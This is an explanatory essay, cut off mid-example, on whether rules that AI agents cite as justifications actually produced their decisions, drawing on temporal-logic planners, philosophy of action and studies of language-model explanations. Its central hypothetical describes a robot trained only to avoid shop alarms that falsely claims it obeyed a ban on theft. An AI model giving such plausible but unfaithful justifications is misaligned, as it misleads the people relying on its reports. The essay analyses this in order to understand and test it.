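# When an agent cites a rule for its decision: is the rule what produced the decision?

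## Rules, decisions and justifications

A rule-citing justification names a rule as the reason for an action. A pedestrian who took the long way round may explain that he did not want to walk across a neighbour's lawn, and a homeless man, asked why he begs instead of robbing people, may answer that robbery is against the law. Both examples come from Pat Langley, an AI researcher who wants robots and other artificial agents to be able to justify their actions in this way. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) calls this ability justified agency. An agent has it if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". A norm, or rule, is a requirement on behaviour over time, and it may be a law, an order, a custom or a moral principle.

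An agent may break some norms to follow one that outranks them, and then cite that norm as its justification. In Langley's main example, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital runs red lights and drives on the pavement. Afterwards he explains that saving a life had priority over traffic law.

The two halves of Langley's definition need not be connected. An agent may act as a norm requires and then cite that norm when asked for a reason, although the norm played no part in the choice. Langley asks whether a plausible story made up after the event should count as an explanation when nobody can interpret how the agent decides. He answers that it should not, and that only genuine insight into why the agent acted will do. But the genuine account and the made-up one can use exactly the same words. The difference lies in the agent's decision procedure, meaning the computation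 that selected the action. A justification is faithful if it correctly reports what in that procedure produced the action.

### A robot in a shop

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot sent to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The person who sent it wants both, but the robot has money for only one. It can pick up an item, put it down, buy an item it has picked up, or leave, and it is physically able to leave with items it hasn't paid for. Its stronger rule is never to leave the shop while holding anything unpaid, and its weaker rule is to leave while holding as many items as possible.

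Both rules can take the form of formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. For the glasses they are:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding(glasses) ∧ ¬bought(glasses))

F (leave ∧ holding(glasses))

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". G means "always", now and at every later step, so the first formula is true if the robot never leaves while holding glasses it has not bought. F means "eventually", now or at some later step, so the second formula is true if the robot at some point leaves holding the glasses. One violation is enough to break a G rule for the whole trip, but we can't be sure the robot has failed an F rule like this one until the trip is over.

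The watch needs the same two formulas. To avoid writing out the formulas for each item, Kasenberg and colleagues extend LTL with variables that stand for objects, and they count the objects for which a rule fails. They call the extension violation enumeration language.

LTL has two more operators, which the shop rules don't use. X means "in the next step". The formula G (buy(glasses) → X bought(glasses)), where the arrow means "if … then", is true if the glasses always count as bought one step after the robot buys them. U means "until". The formula (¬leave) U bought(glasses) is true if the robot stays in the shop until it has bought the glasses. This would be a stricter rule than the ban on theft, because a robot that leaves without taking anything would break it without having stolen anything.

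A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through, here one complete shopping trip. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions, covering also the situations that the robot never meets on a given trip. The violation cost of a trajectory is a number for how badly it breaks a rule, and in the shop that number is a count of items. The main possibilities are these:

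| What the robot does | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys the watch, takes the glasses unpaid | 1 | 0 |
| Takes both unpaid | 2 | 0 |

The robot chooses among these rows by comparing the rules' weights and priorities. Weights determine how much each rule counts against others of equal rank. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives the general case, in which an agent that can satisfy either one rule or two others of the same rank will satisfy the one only if its weight is greater than the other two weights combined. Priorities rank the rules, and no gain on a lower-priority rule, however large, can make up for breaking a higher-priority one.

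In the shop example, if both rules had the same rank, the choice between stealing the second item and leaving it behind would depend on the weights, and the robot would stay honest only as long as its designer had given theft the larger weight. But the ban on theft has the higher priority, which rules out the last two rows whatever the weights are. Leaving with nothing is worse than buying something. The first two rows tie, so although the robot buys the glasses, the rules would equally have allowed it to buy the watch.

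When asked why it did not leave with everything, this robot answers that it could have, but "that would have broken more important rules". The program derives this answer from the same ranked rules it used to plan the trip.

### Where the rules come from

In the shop, people wrote the rules. An agent can also infer rules by watching others, and then the rules may be wrong.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, inferred rules from observed behaviour and expressed them in linear temporal logic (LTL). Their program searches for short formulas that fit the observed trajectories better than they fit random behaviour. In one test, the demonstrator's true rule was G good, "always be in the good state", but its attempts to bring about that state succeeded only one time in a hundred. When the program used only the states that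 occurred, 18 of 20 runs settled on a formula that no trajectory can satisfy. When it also used the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs found the true rule.

The second test used a cleaning robot with the rule G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which means that at every point the robot must keep vacuuming until the room is clean. No run returned this rule as a best solution. Every run instead returned the simpler G roomClean, "the room is always clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz reasonably remark that the simpler formula is arguably the better description, because a robot that follows it produces the same trajectories. But a robot that cites one rule while following the other gives the wrong reason for its actions, and you could not tell this from the trajectories.

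Such methods also depend on good observations. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that existing approaches typically assume the demonstrations are correct or, at worst, mislabelled, while records of real systems contain errors from faulty sensors and gaps from lost data.

Current language models have trouble with the same task in a social setting. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, and let it watch the others and see who was penalised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without violating the norm in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the rule. In one episode the model believed that agents must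 keep their distance from members of other groups. It had seen others make 173 moves that contradicted this without being penalised, but it revised the belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mistake in a debate setting where agents shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden norm. The experimenters gave some of these agents personal habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the model wrote down a rule that required this symbol but also a second symbol and two words that were only habits of individual agents. An agent that cited this rule would be citing something partly true.

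### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose the shopping robot brings home the glasses and says, "I did not take the watch because stealing is forbidden." A listener may want to know whether the rule is a good one, whether the action complied with it, and whether the rule produced the action. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Whether a rule is good is a question for ethics, law or local custom, and the answer doesn't depend on how the robot works internally. Anyone who has the robot's trajectory can check whether it complied by testing the rule's formula against that trajectory. For the ban on theft, the count of stolen items is zero. Neither the rule's merit nor the robot's compliance explains why the robot left the watch.

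Imagine a second robot that has no rule about theft. Its makers trained it in shops with an alarm at the door, giving it points for every item it brought home and taking away a great many whenever the alarm went off. Sent to the same shop with the same money, it too buys the glasses, leaves the watch and comes home. If it then produces the same sentence about stealing, the rule it cites is still sound and its action still complies with that rule, but the sentence is false because the alarm kept it from taking the watch. In a shop where the alarm is broken, it might well take both items, and an owner who believed the sentence would have had no warning.

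A justification can also be faithful when the rule it cites doesn't exist. An agent in GPT-5.6 Sol's position in the simulated community could refuse to walk past a stranger and explain that agents must keep their distance from other groups. The community has no such rule, but the justification is faithful if the agent's belief in it steered its path. This kind of error is useful because whoever hears the justification learns what the agent has got wrong.

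A rule book and a record of the trip are enough to answer the first two questions. Answering the third requires evidence about the decision procedure, or about what the robot would have done in other circumstances. Which circumstances matter depends on whether the claim is that the rule was necessary or sufficient for the action.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Both terms are standard in research on explaining machine-learning systems. The sentence about stealing is equally plausible from either robot, but it is faithful only from the first.

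Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator added to an existing model and trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model reached its decision. Its output is a post-hoc justification, which a separate process produces after the decision. Such a justification may be right, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

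Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because a clumsy one would at least have given the judge a reason to doubt it.

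Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

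Jacovi and Goldberg are stricter than Langley on one point. He wants designers to build agents whose decision-making is transparent, and he holds that opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice. In response to a similar argument that others have made about interpretable models, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify before anyone relies on it. They are more lenient on another point, because they expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful in every case, since an explanation is an approximation and leaves things out. They therefore want to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. The second robot shows why this is sensible. Its answer about the watch is wrong, but if asked why it bought anything at all, it might answer that it was supposed to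 bring home as much as it could. That is close to the truth, because its training did reward every item.

### Five ways of deciding

How far a cited rule can be faithful depends on what the agent computes when it decides. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sorts norm-following agents into those that reason from explicit norms, those that learn acceptable behaviour from data or from penalties, and hybrids of the two. Agents that reason from norms are transparent but struggle in large and uncertain environments; agents that learn cope better there, but offer no guarantee of what exactly they have learned. The shopping robot's own planner runs into the first problem. In the slides for their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues describe it as impractical for nontrivial domains. Designers of larger systems therefore have reason to use something else, and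 the same sentence about the watch could come from any of these decision procedures:

- an exact planner, which works out the best policy for its ranked rules, as the robot in the shop does;
- an approximate planner, which has the same rules but examines only some of the possible trajectories;
- a combination of explicit rules with a learned reward, where either may have tipped the decision;
- a neural policy, in which a trained network maps situations to actions and contains no written rule;
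- a language model, which can generate both the choice of action and the sentence that justifies it.

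## When a cited rule explains an action

Each of these procedures can lead an agent to do what a rule requires, but it is harder to say when the agent did it because of the rule. Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, who also comply with rules for unrelated reasons.

### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the problem its modern form in 1963, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitudes include moral views and social conventions, so a shopper who respects the law and believes it requires leaving the watch has a reason to leave it.

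A person may have a reason to do something, do it, and still have acted for a different reason. Davidson discusses a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, so he has a reason to raise it, but he may be waving to a friend instead. Davidson argues that the reason explains the action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and he takes this "because" to mean ordinary causation.

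According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and his essay did the most to make the causal view dominant again. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that the causal view cannot explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another without adding that the first was motivationally stronger, and that opponents of the view can add this too. The two sides disagree about how to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it, but on either account a justification that cites a rule can be wrong about why the agent acted.

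The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts. In one of its examples, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then cites child obesity in a speech, she gives a normative reason for the tax that was not her motivating reason.

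The entry adds a third kind, explanatory reasons, because a mistaken agent's motivating reason cannot explain what it did. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful. She hasn't been, so only his belief that she has can explain the killing. An agent that obeys a norm its community doesn't have makes the same kind of mistake, so any test of an explanation's faithfulness has to concern the rule as the agent understands it.

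### Four conditions

For an agent that cites a rule, these distinctions lead to four conditions:

1. The rule applied. The situation was one that the rule, as the agent holds it, covers. In a shop that gave its watches away, the ban on theft would have no bearing on the watch.
2. The action complied with the rule.
3. The rule, or something that does its work, is present in the decision procedure.
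4. Changing the rule would change the action.

Both shopping robots pass the first two tests. The robot that plans with ranked rules also passes the other two, because the ban is one of the formulas it plans with, and it would walk out with both items if its owner deleted the ban. The robot that learned to avoid alarms fails both, because it contains no ban and would still leave the watch behind if theft became legal but the shops kept their alarms on.

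The third condition allows for substitutes because a rule can shape a decision without anybody consulting it. A programmer might replace the formula with a line of code that removes unpaid items from the list of things the robot may carry through the door. People do something similar. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner without loss of life after its engines had lost all thrust, said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his case in considering whether every good reason must be one that it makes sense to deliberate about. His passengers' safety probably still influenced how he flew, since pilots train for emergencies so that they can protect passengers without stopping to think about them.

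A substitute for a rule can guide decisions as the rule would only if it responds to what the rule is about. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but only because he expects praise and a reward. The child's danger figures in his decision, but not as a moral reason, and he might well stay outside if nobody were there to praise him. Similarly, the second robot's aversion to alarms matches a ban on theft only where alarms work. A penalty learned in training could replace the ban, but it would have to apply to theft itself rather than to the sound of the alarm.

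The third condition is still needed when an action meets the fourth by changing with the rule. A case from a later essay of Davidson's, quoted by Speaks (2004) in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, shows why. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. As the philosopher Bill Brewer points out, letting go depends causally on this belief and desire, and they are a reason for letting go, but the climber does not let go for that reason. Speaks notes that Davidson's 1963 essay gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. A complete account would have to add that the reason caused the action "in the right way", which is difficult to spell out.

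The same thing could happen to a robot. Suppose checking the ban on theft slows its planner so much that the robot runs out of time and falls back on a preset routine of going home with whatever it has paid for. Without the ban, it would have finished planning and taken both items. The ban is present, and the action complies with it and depends on it, yet the robot never got as far as rejecting the watch on the grounds that taking it would be theft. So the third condition must require that the rule count against an option because the option would break it, not just that the rule be somewhere in the program. An engineer can check this in a planner by following its comparisons step by step, but it is much harder to check in a person or a large neural network.

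An agent's own ranking of its rules doesn't show which one produced its decision either. Davidson, writing about weakness of will, held that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best. Someone may sincerely put honesty first and still leave the watch mainly out of fear of the police. The two reasons can't differ in an exact planner, because it computes its choice from the ranking, but this isn't true of agents in general.

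### When two rules each suffice

A rule is necessary for an action if the action would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it would produce the action even without the other influences. For the first robot, the ban on theft is necessary for leaving the shop with one item instead of two. It is also sufficient for this, because a robot that has money for only one item and obeys the ban can't leave with both, whatever its other goals. But the ban is not sufficient for buying the glasses, because a robot with no other rule might just as well leave with nothing.

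Taken literally, the fourth condition tests whether the agent would have acted differently without the rule. This test fails when a decision is overdetermined, meaning that more than one reason was sufficient for it. Suppose the robot tends to drop things, so its owner adds a rule, ranked as high as the ban on theft, that it must never carry more than one item out of a shop. Without the ban, the robot would still come home with one item, though perhaps without having paid for it. Without the one-item limit, it would still come home with one item, because it can't pay for two. The test therefore implies that neither rule kept the robot from taking both items, when in fact both did.

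One way to fix the simple test is to look for minimal sufficient sets of reasons, which are enough for the action but would not be if any member were removed. A rule counts as a reason for the action if it belongs to at least one such set. The robot's decision to leave with a single item has two, {ban on theft} and {one-item limit}, so either rule is a correct reason to cite. If an action has only one minimal sufficient set, each rule in it is necessary, and the simple test gives the right answer.

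The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another repair in their work on actual causation. They still ask whether the outcome would have been different, but they allow other facts to change first. Once the one-item limit is removed, deleting the ban changes what the robot does, so the ban helps cause the outcome. By the same reasoning, so does the limit. Hana Chockler and Halpern later defined degrees of responsibility, which shrink as more facts have to change before a cause makes a difference. Here one other rule has to be removed first, so each rule has a responsibility of one half.

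Either repair weakens the fourth condition, which now requires only that changing the rule would change the action once other sufficient reasons are removed. On its own this would be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with two reasons to vacuum the house early in the morning. There will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person might act on both reasons, or might recognise both and act on only one. If they act on only one, the other might have been enough, but it didn't produce the vacuuming. The sets should therefore contain only reasons that pass the third condition.

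An access-control program may check its rules in order and stop at the first one that blocks a request. That rule produced the decision, even if a later rule would have blocked the request had the first been deleted.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, as Tim Miller reported in a 2019 survey of what the social sciences have to say about explanation. Often they leave the alternative unspoken. For the original shopping robot, with its two ranked rules, it makes a large difference which alternative they have in mind:

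| Why did the robot buy the glasses and leave … | What explains it |
|---|---|
| rather than buy the glasses and take the watch unpaid? | The ban on theft |
| rather than leave with nothing? | The rule to bring home as many items as possible |
| rather than buy the watch and leave? | Neither rule, because they rank the two outcomes equally |

The last choice depends on how the program breaks ties, perhaps on which item comes first in a list. If the owner would have preferred the watch and asks why the robot came home with glasses, "because stealing is forbidden" is the wrong answer. It would be a faithful answer to someone who asked why the robot didn't take both. Whether a rule is necessary or sufficient also depends on which two alternatives are being compared. The ban is necessary for the first contrast in the table but irrelevant to the third.

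Whether a reason explains an action also depends on how one describes the action. In one of Davidson's examples, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action under four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it isn't his reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, when the robot left the watch on the counter, it also left it there for the next customer, but the ban on theft is not evidence that the robot is considerate towards other shoppers.

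### A family turned down twice

Overdetermined decisions are common where eligibility depends on a list of conditions, because each condition can exclude a person on its own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies the explanations that language models write for such decisions. In one constructed case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The rules bar anyone with net assets over $100,000 and anyone who owns a home suitable to live in. The family is ineligible under both rules.

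Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B generated the explanation that "the net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000" and cited the right regulation. This is all true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will reject it again because the family still owns a home. Similarly, if the shopping robot cites only the one-item limit and its owner lifts that limit, the robot will still come home with one item.

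Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. Let D be the decision function, which maps every possible application to "allow" or "deny", and let x be an application that it denies. Some facts in x define what the person is asking for, such as the type of grant in an application for student aid. These have to stay fixed, because applying for something else isn't a way to get what one wanted. Let Δ be the set of other facts that the explanation cites as reasons. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is an application y such that

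D(y) = allow, and y differs from x only in facts that belong to Δ.

Leaving aside the facts that define the request, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every minimal sufficient set. If Δ misses a set, all the facts in that set stay the same, and they are enough for another denial. If Δ includes a fact from every set, the facts that stay fixed no longer guarantee a denial, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval. The family's minimal sufficient sets are {assets} and {home}, which share no facts, so an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites both.

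Arunkumar presents this as a restatement of a known relation between the facts that suffice for a decision and the facts that could reverse it. The facts that could reverse the decision answer the contrastive question that matters to the family, namely why the authority turned the family down rather than admitting it.

### Correct reasons and useful ones

To see how often this goes wrong, Arunkumar turned seven existing rule systems into small programs. Four control access to documents, code and computing clusters. The other three are the US rules on food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. Each program has at most a few thousand possible cases, so Arunkumar could compute every reason for every denial. Arunkumar then drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one from each system.

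Twenty language models, from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received a request, its denial and the rules. By default, they had to explain the denial in two to four sentences for an audit log. Qwen3-14B, one of the twenty, then listed the facts that each explanation cited as reasons, including in its own explanations, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations this way and also labelled 200 of them by hand. The hand labels agreed with the automatic results in 95% of cases on whether changing the cited facts could reverse the decision.

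The rules alone account for much of the problem. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons have no single correct reason that gives recourse. The exception is an example policy for the code-hosting site GitHub, where all the reasons for a denial share a fact about the person's role, so changing that fact defeats them all. These percentages count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants, so they do not show how often this happens to people.

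Arunkumar's main result on explanations is about whether naming a correct reason predicts recourse. This was measured with AUROC, the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting half. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. On denials with a single reason, whether the explanation named a reason that had really applied had an AUROC of 0.93 for the 11 smallest open models. On denials with several reasons, the figure was 0.49 for all 20 models together. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person with another denial. Explanations that covered one reason in full gave recourse 49% of the time, compared with 75% for those that covered two or more.

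Arunkumar also had three of the twenty models judge a sample of the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks out of five, and their marks barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

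The best models do much better than the family's case might suggest. On denials with several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. Instructing models to name every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 that had been below 90%. Arunkumar also tried instructing three models to tell the person what would need to change, which made almost no difference. These figures are generous, because an explanation passes the recourse validity test if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial, even a change it never suggested. When a program literally followed advice from the same three models, the advice succeeded in only 59% to 64% of the cases that had passed the test.

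A separate program denied the request, and the language model only explained the decision. The study therefore shows that explanations can be incomplete, but not that models misreport their own reasons. Most work on faithfulness compares an explanation with the model that produced it, a comparison that doesn't apply here. Gemma's explanation to the family does meet the four conditions when compared with the program's rules, if the fourth is read in its weaker form. The assets limit applied, the denial followed it, the program used it, and it would have decided the outcome if there had been no rule on home ownership.

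A complete explanation doesn't always give applicants useful advice either. In between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons in the three benefit systems, applicants can do nothing to get what they are asking for, because facts they cannot change, such as citizenship, are enough to deny that request.

A smaller experiment in the same study separates the two properties more clearly, using an invented gate for an AI agent's actions. The gate checks its blocking rules in order and applies the first match, so a single rule decides each blocked request. Claude Haiku 4.5 named that rule in 95% of its explanations and gave recourse in 75%. Qwen2.5-14B named it in only 52% but gave recourse slightly more often, in 78%, because it more often listed several of the rules that would have blocked the request.

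## Justifications computed from the planner's own rules

Unlike the language models in that study, the shopping robot explains its own decisions, using the same rules and planner that it used to choose its actions. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the planner and the explanation algorithm in their 2020 paper. Their 2019 paper contains the method for turning formulas into English and most of the dialogues about the shop.

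### Each rule becomes an automaton

The planner first turns every rule into a finite automaton, a machine that takes in a trajectory one state at a time and changes its own state according to fixed transitions. The automaton for the ban on stealing the glasses needs only two states. It starts in "no theft" and moves permanently to "theft" as soon as the robot leaves with glasses it has not bought. The automaton for the goal of bringing the glasses home starts in "not yet" and moves to "done" when the robot leaves with them.

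Such simple automata work because a finite stretch of behaviour can show that the robot has broken the ban or achieved the goal. A trip that includes a theft is a bad prefix for the ban, because every continuation of the trip violates it. A trip in which the robot has left with the glasses is a good prefix for the goal, because every continuation satisfies it. A rule is safe if every trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix. The 2020 paper swaps these two definitions, but its automata follow the usual ones. The planner accepts only safe and co-safe rules. It could not use a rule requiring the robot to keep returning to the shop forever, because no finite series of trips can show whether the robot will comply.

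Each of these automata concerns one item, whereas the robot's rules cover everything in the shop. In violation enumeration language, the two rules are:

⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

Kasenberg and colleagues call the o in angle brackets a costly variable because each object for which the formula fails adds one to the violation cost. The planner treats each rule as a set of formulas, one per object, all with the same weight and priority, so a shop with two items needs four automata.

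The language also has the ordinary quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for at least one"), but they would give the robot a different goal. If the second rule began with ∀o, the robot would have to leave with every item or break the rule completely. It can't afford every item, so an honest robot would break the rule whether it bought one item or none, and the rule would give it no reason to buy anything. With a costly variable, bringing home one item is better than bringing home none.

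### One model for the shop and the rules

The planner's model of the shop is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In the shop these probabilities are all zero or one, so each action the robot takes in a given state has only one possible result.

The planner then combines this model with the automata. A state of the combined model, called the product MDP, is a list

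(s, q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄)

in which s is the state of the shop and each q is the current state of one automaton. The automata keep track of whatever the rules require the planner to know about the past. This allows the planner to choose the next action from the current product state alone, even when a rule concerns the whole trip.

The drawback is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of automata. Four automata with two states each can multiply it by 16, and the 20 automata needed for ten items in the shop could multiply it by more than a million. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms take exponential time in the number of rules.

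In the product model, a safe rule scores −1 once the robot has violated it, and a co-safe rule scores 1 once the robot has satisfied it. Until then, either kind scores 0. The reward for an action is the change in these scores, so the rewards over a trip add up to the final scores minus the initial ones. If the robot buys the glasses and goes home, it scores 0 on both bans, 1 for the glasses and 0 for the watch. Under the violation costs in the 2019 paper, the same trip counts as no items stolen and one left behind. Both methods rank the trips in the same order.

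### Priority first, weight second

Suppose rule i has weight wᵢ, and the trajectory τ has violation cost vᵢ(τ) for that rule. The total cost of τ at priority p is

c_p(τ) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(τ), summed over the rules with priority p.

The planner compares two trajectories at the highest priority where their totals differ and prefers the one with the lower total. It ignores all lower priorities.

In the shop, the ban on theft has priority 1, the goal of bringing items home has priority 0, and both have weight 1. We can write the costs of a trip as a pair, with the number of items stolen first and the number left behind second:

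| Trip | Cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one item | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Take nothing | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Steal both | (2, 0) | 4 |

If both rules had the same priority, the planner would add the two numbers, and buying one item would tie with buying one and stealing the other.

A larger weight for theft would break this tie, but in general the weight would have to exceed everything the robot could gain on other rules by stealing. If the robot could carry home twenty more paid items by stealing one trolley, a weight of ten for theft would not be enough. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that a designer may not know in advance how many objects there will be. They add that priorities keep moral norms and safety constraints visibly separate from preferences the robot may trade off.

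The planner finds the best policy by value iteration. It gives every product state a provisional value, then repeatedly updates each state's value using the best action available there and the value of the state that action leads to, until the values stop changing. Suppose the robot is holding the glasses, which it has paid for, and the watch, which it hasn't. If it leaves now, the trip's cost will be (1, 0). If it puts the watch down first, the cost will be (0, 1), which is better, so the policy for this state is to put the watch down. The policy includes this instruction even though a robot that follows the policy from the start never picks up both items.

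Value iteration can respect priorities by handling objectives one at a time, in order of importance. For a related class of problems, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first optimises the most important objective, discards every action that is not optimal for it, and then uses the next objective to choose among the remaining actions. The method can also keep actions that fall short of the optimum by a small margin. The planner could then accept a slightly worse result on a higher objective to improve a lower one, so "no gain can outweigh a breach" would be only approximately true. In the shop, a margin of less than one item would make no difference, because the robot can only steal whole items.

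### What changed from the earlier planner

The priorities were new in this line of work. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had used only weights. Its planner could suspend a norm for one time step by taking a penalty equal to the norm's weight, and it discounted later penalties by a factor of 0.99 per time step.

The test case was a vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and prevent injury to people (40,000). In one scenario, the robot finds broken glass while a person is on the phone in the next room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Ignoring it would carry a penalty of at least 5,001, because the person might walk in. The robot therefore warns the person, perhaps interrupting the call, and then leaves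 the glass on the floor for good. The expected penalty is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 for the interruption plus 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for a room that is never clean again, or 103.96 in total.

The robot could justify this by saying that staying undamaged matters more than having a clean room, but its choice depended on the discount as well as on the norms and their weights. If each step had counted 0.996 times as much as the one before, a permanently dirty room would have carried a total penalty of 250, and the robot would have vacuumed up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. The 2020 planner adds up its rewards for keeping rules without a discount, and it counts each formula as satisfied or violated for the trip as a whole, so fewer numbers outside the rules could decide between two trips.

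### How the robot answers "why"

A user can ask whether some property ψ held on the trip, or why it held. Like the rules, ψ is a temporal logic formula that has to be safe or co-safe. "Why ψ?" could mean several things, and the slides for the 2020 paper adopt one reading: Kasenberg and colleagues take it to ask why the agent acted in such a way that ψ came true. The algorithm answers in up to three steps:

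1. It checks that ψ was true of the actual trip. In the shop, "Why didn't you buy anything?" fails this check, and the robot replies, "I bought the glasses."
2. It checks whether ψ could have been false. It does this by planning again with "not ψ" as the only rule. When the user asks, "Why didn't you buy everything?", the planner finds no trip on which the robot buys both items, so the robot replies that this was impossible.
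3. It adds "not ψ" to the robot's rules with a higher priority than any of them and plans once more. The new plan is the best trip, by the robot's own rules, on which ψ is false. The algorithm then compares it with the actual trip.

Step 3 needs only one alternative because no other trip on which ψ is false follows the rules better. The planning problem still includes the robot's own rules, so the alternative trip breaks them only as much as needed to make ψ false.

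There are four types of answer. *Query true* confirms a property that the user asked about without asking why. *Query false* corrects the user, who may have asked either a plain question or a "why" question with a false premise. The other two types answer only "why" questions. *Negated query impossible* reports that the robot could not have made ψ false, and *alternative query* gives the comparison from step 3. Only an alternative query can justify an action by citing a rule, because the other three types report only what happened or what was possible.

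The reading of "why" also excludes some true explanations. The robot came home with one item partly because its owner didn't give it enough money for two. The algorithm can't include this in its explanation, even when it reports that buying both items was impossible. Kasenberg and colleagues note that it doesn't identify what in the environment made something impossible, and they suggest adding a causal model to do this.

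### Evidence that a trip broke a rule

An alternative query contains the alternative trip and lists the rules that each of the two trips violates. For each listed rule, it also gives what Kasenberg and colleagues call minimal evidence, the smallest set of facts about the trip that proves the violation. A fact is a pair (t, ℓ), where t is a time step and ℓ states that something is true or false at that step. A set of facts E proves that the trajectory τ violates the rule φ if all the facts in E are true of τ and every trajectory with these facts violates φ.

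In a simpler version of the shop, there is one item for sale and the robot has no money. It leaves at once and so fails to bring the item home. To prove this, the evidence has to cover every time step:

{(0, ¬holding), (1, ¬holding)}

The alternative trip is to pick up the item and walk out, which breaks the ban on theft. Here a single moment is enough:

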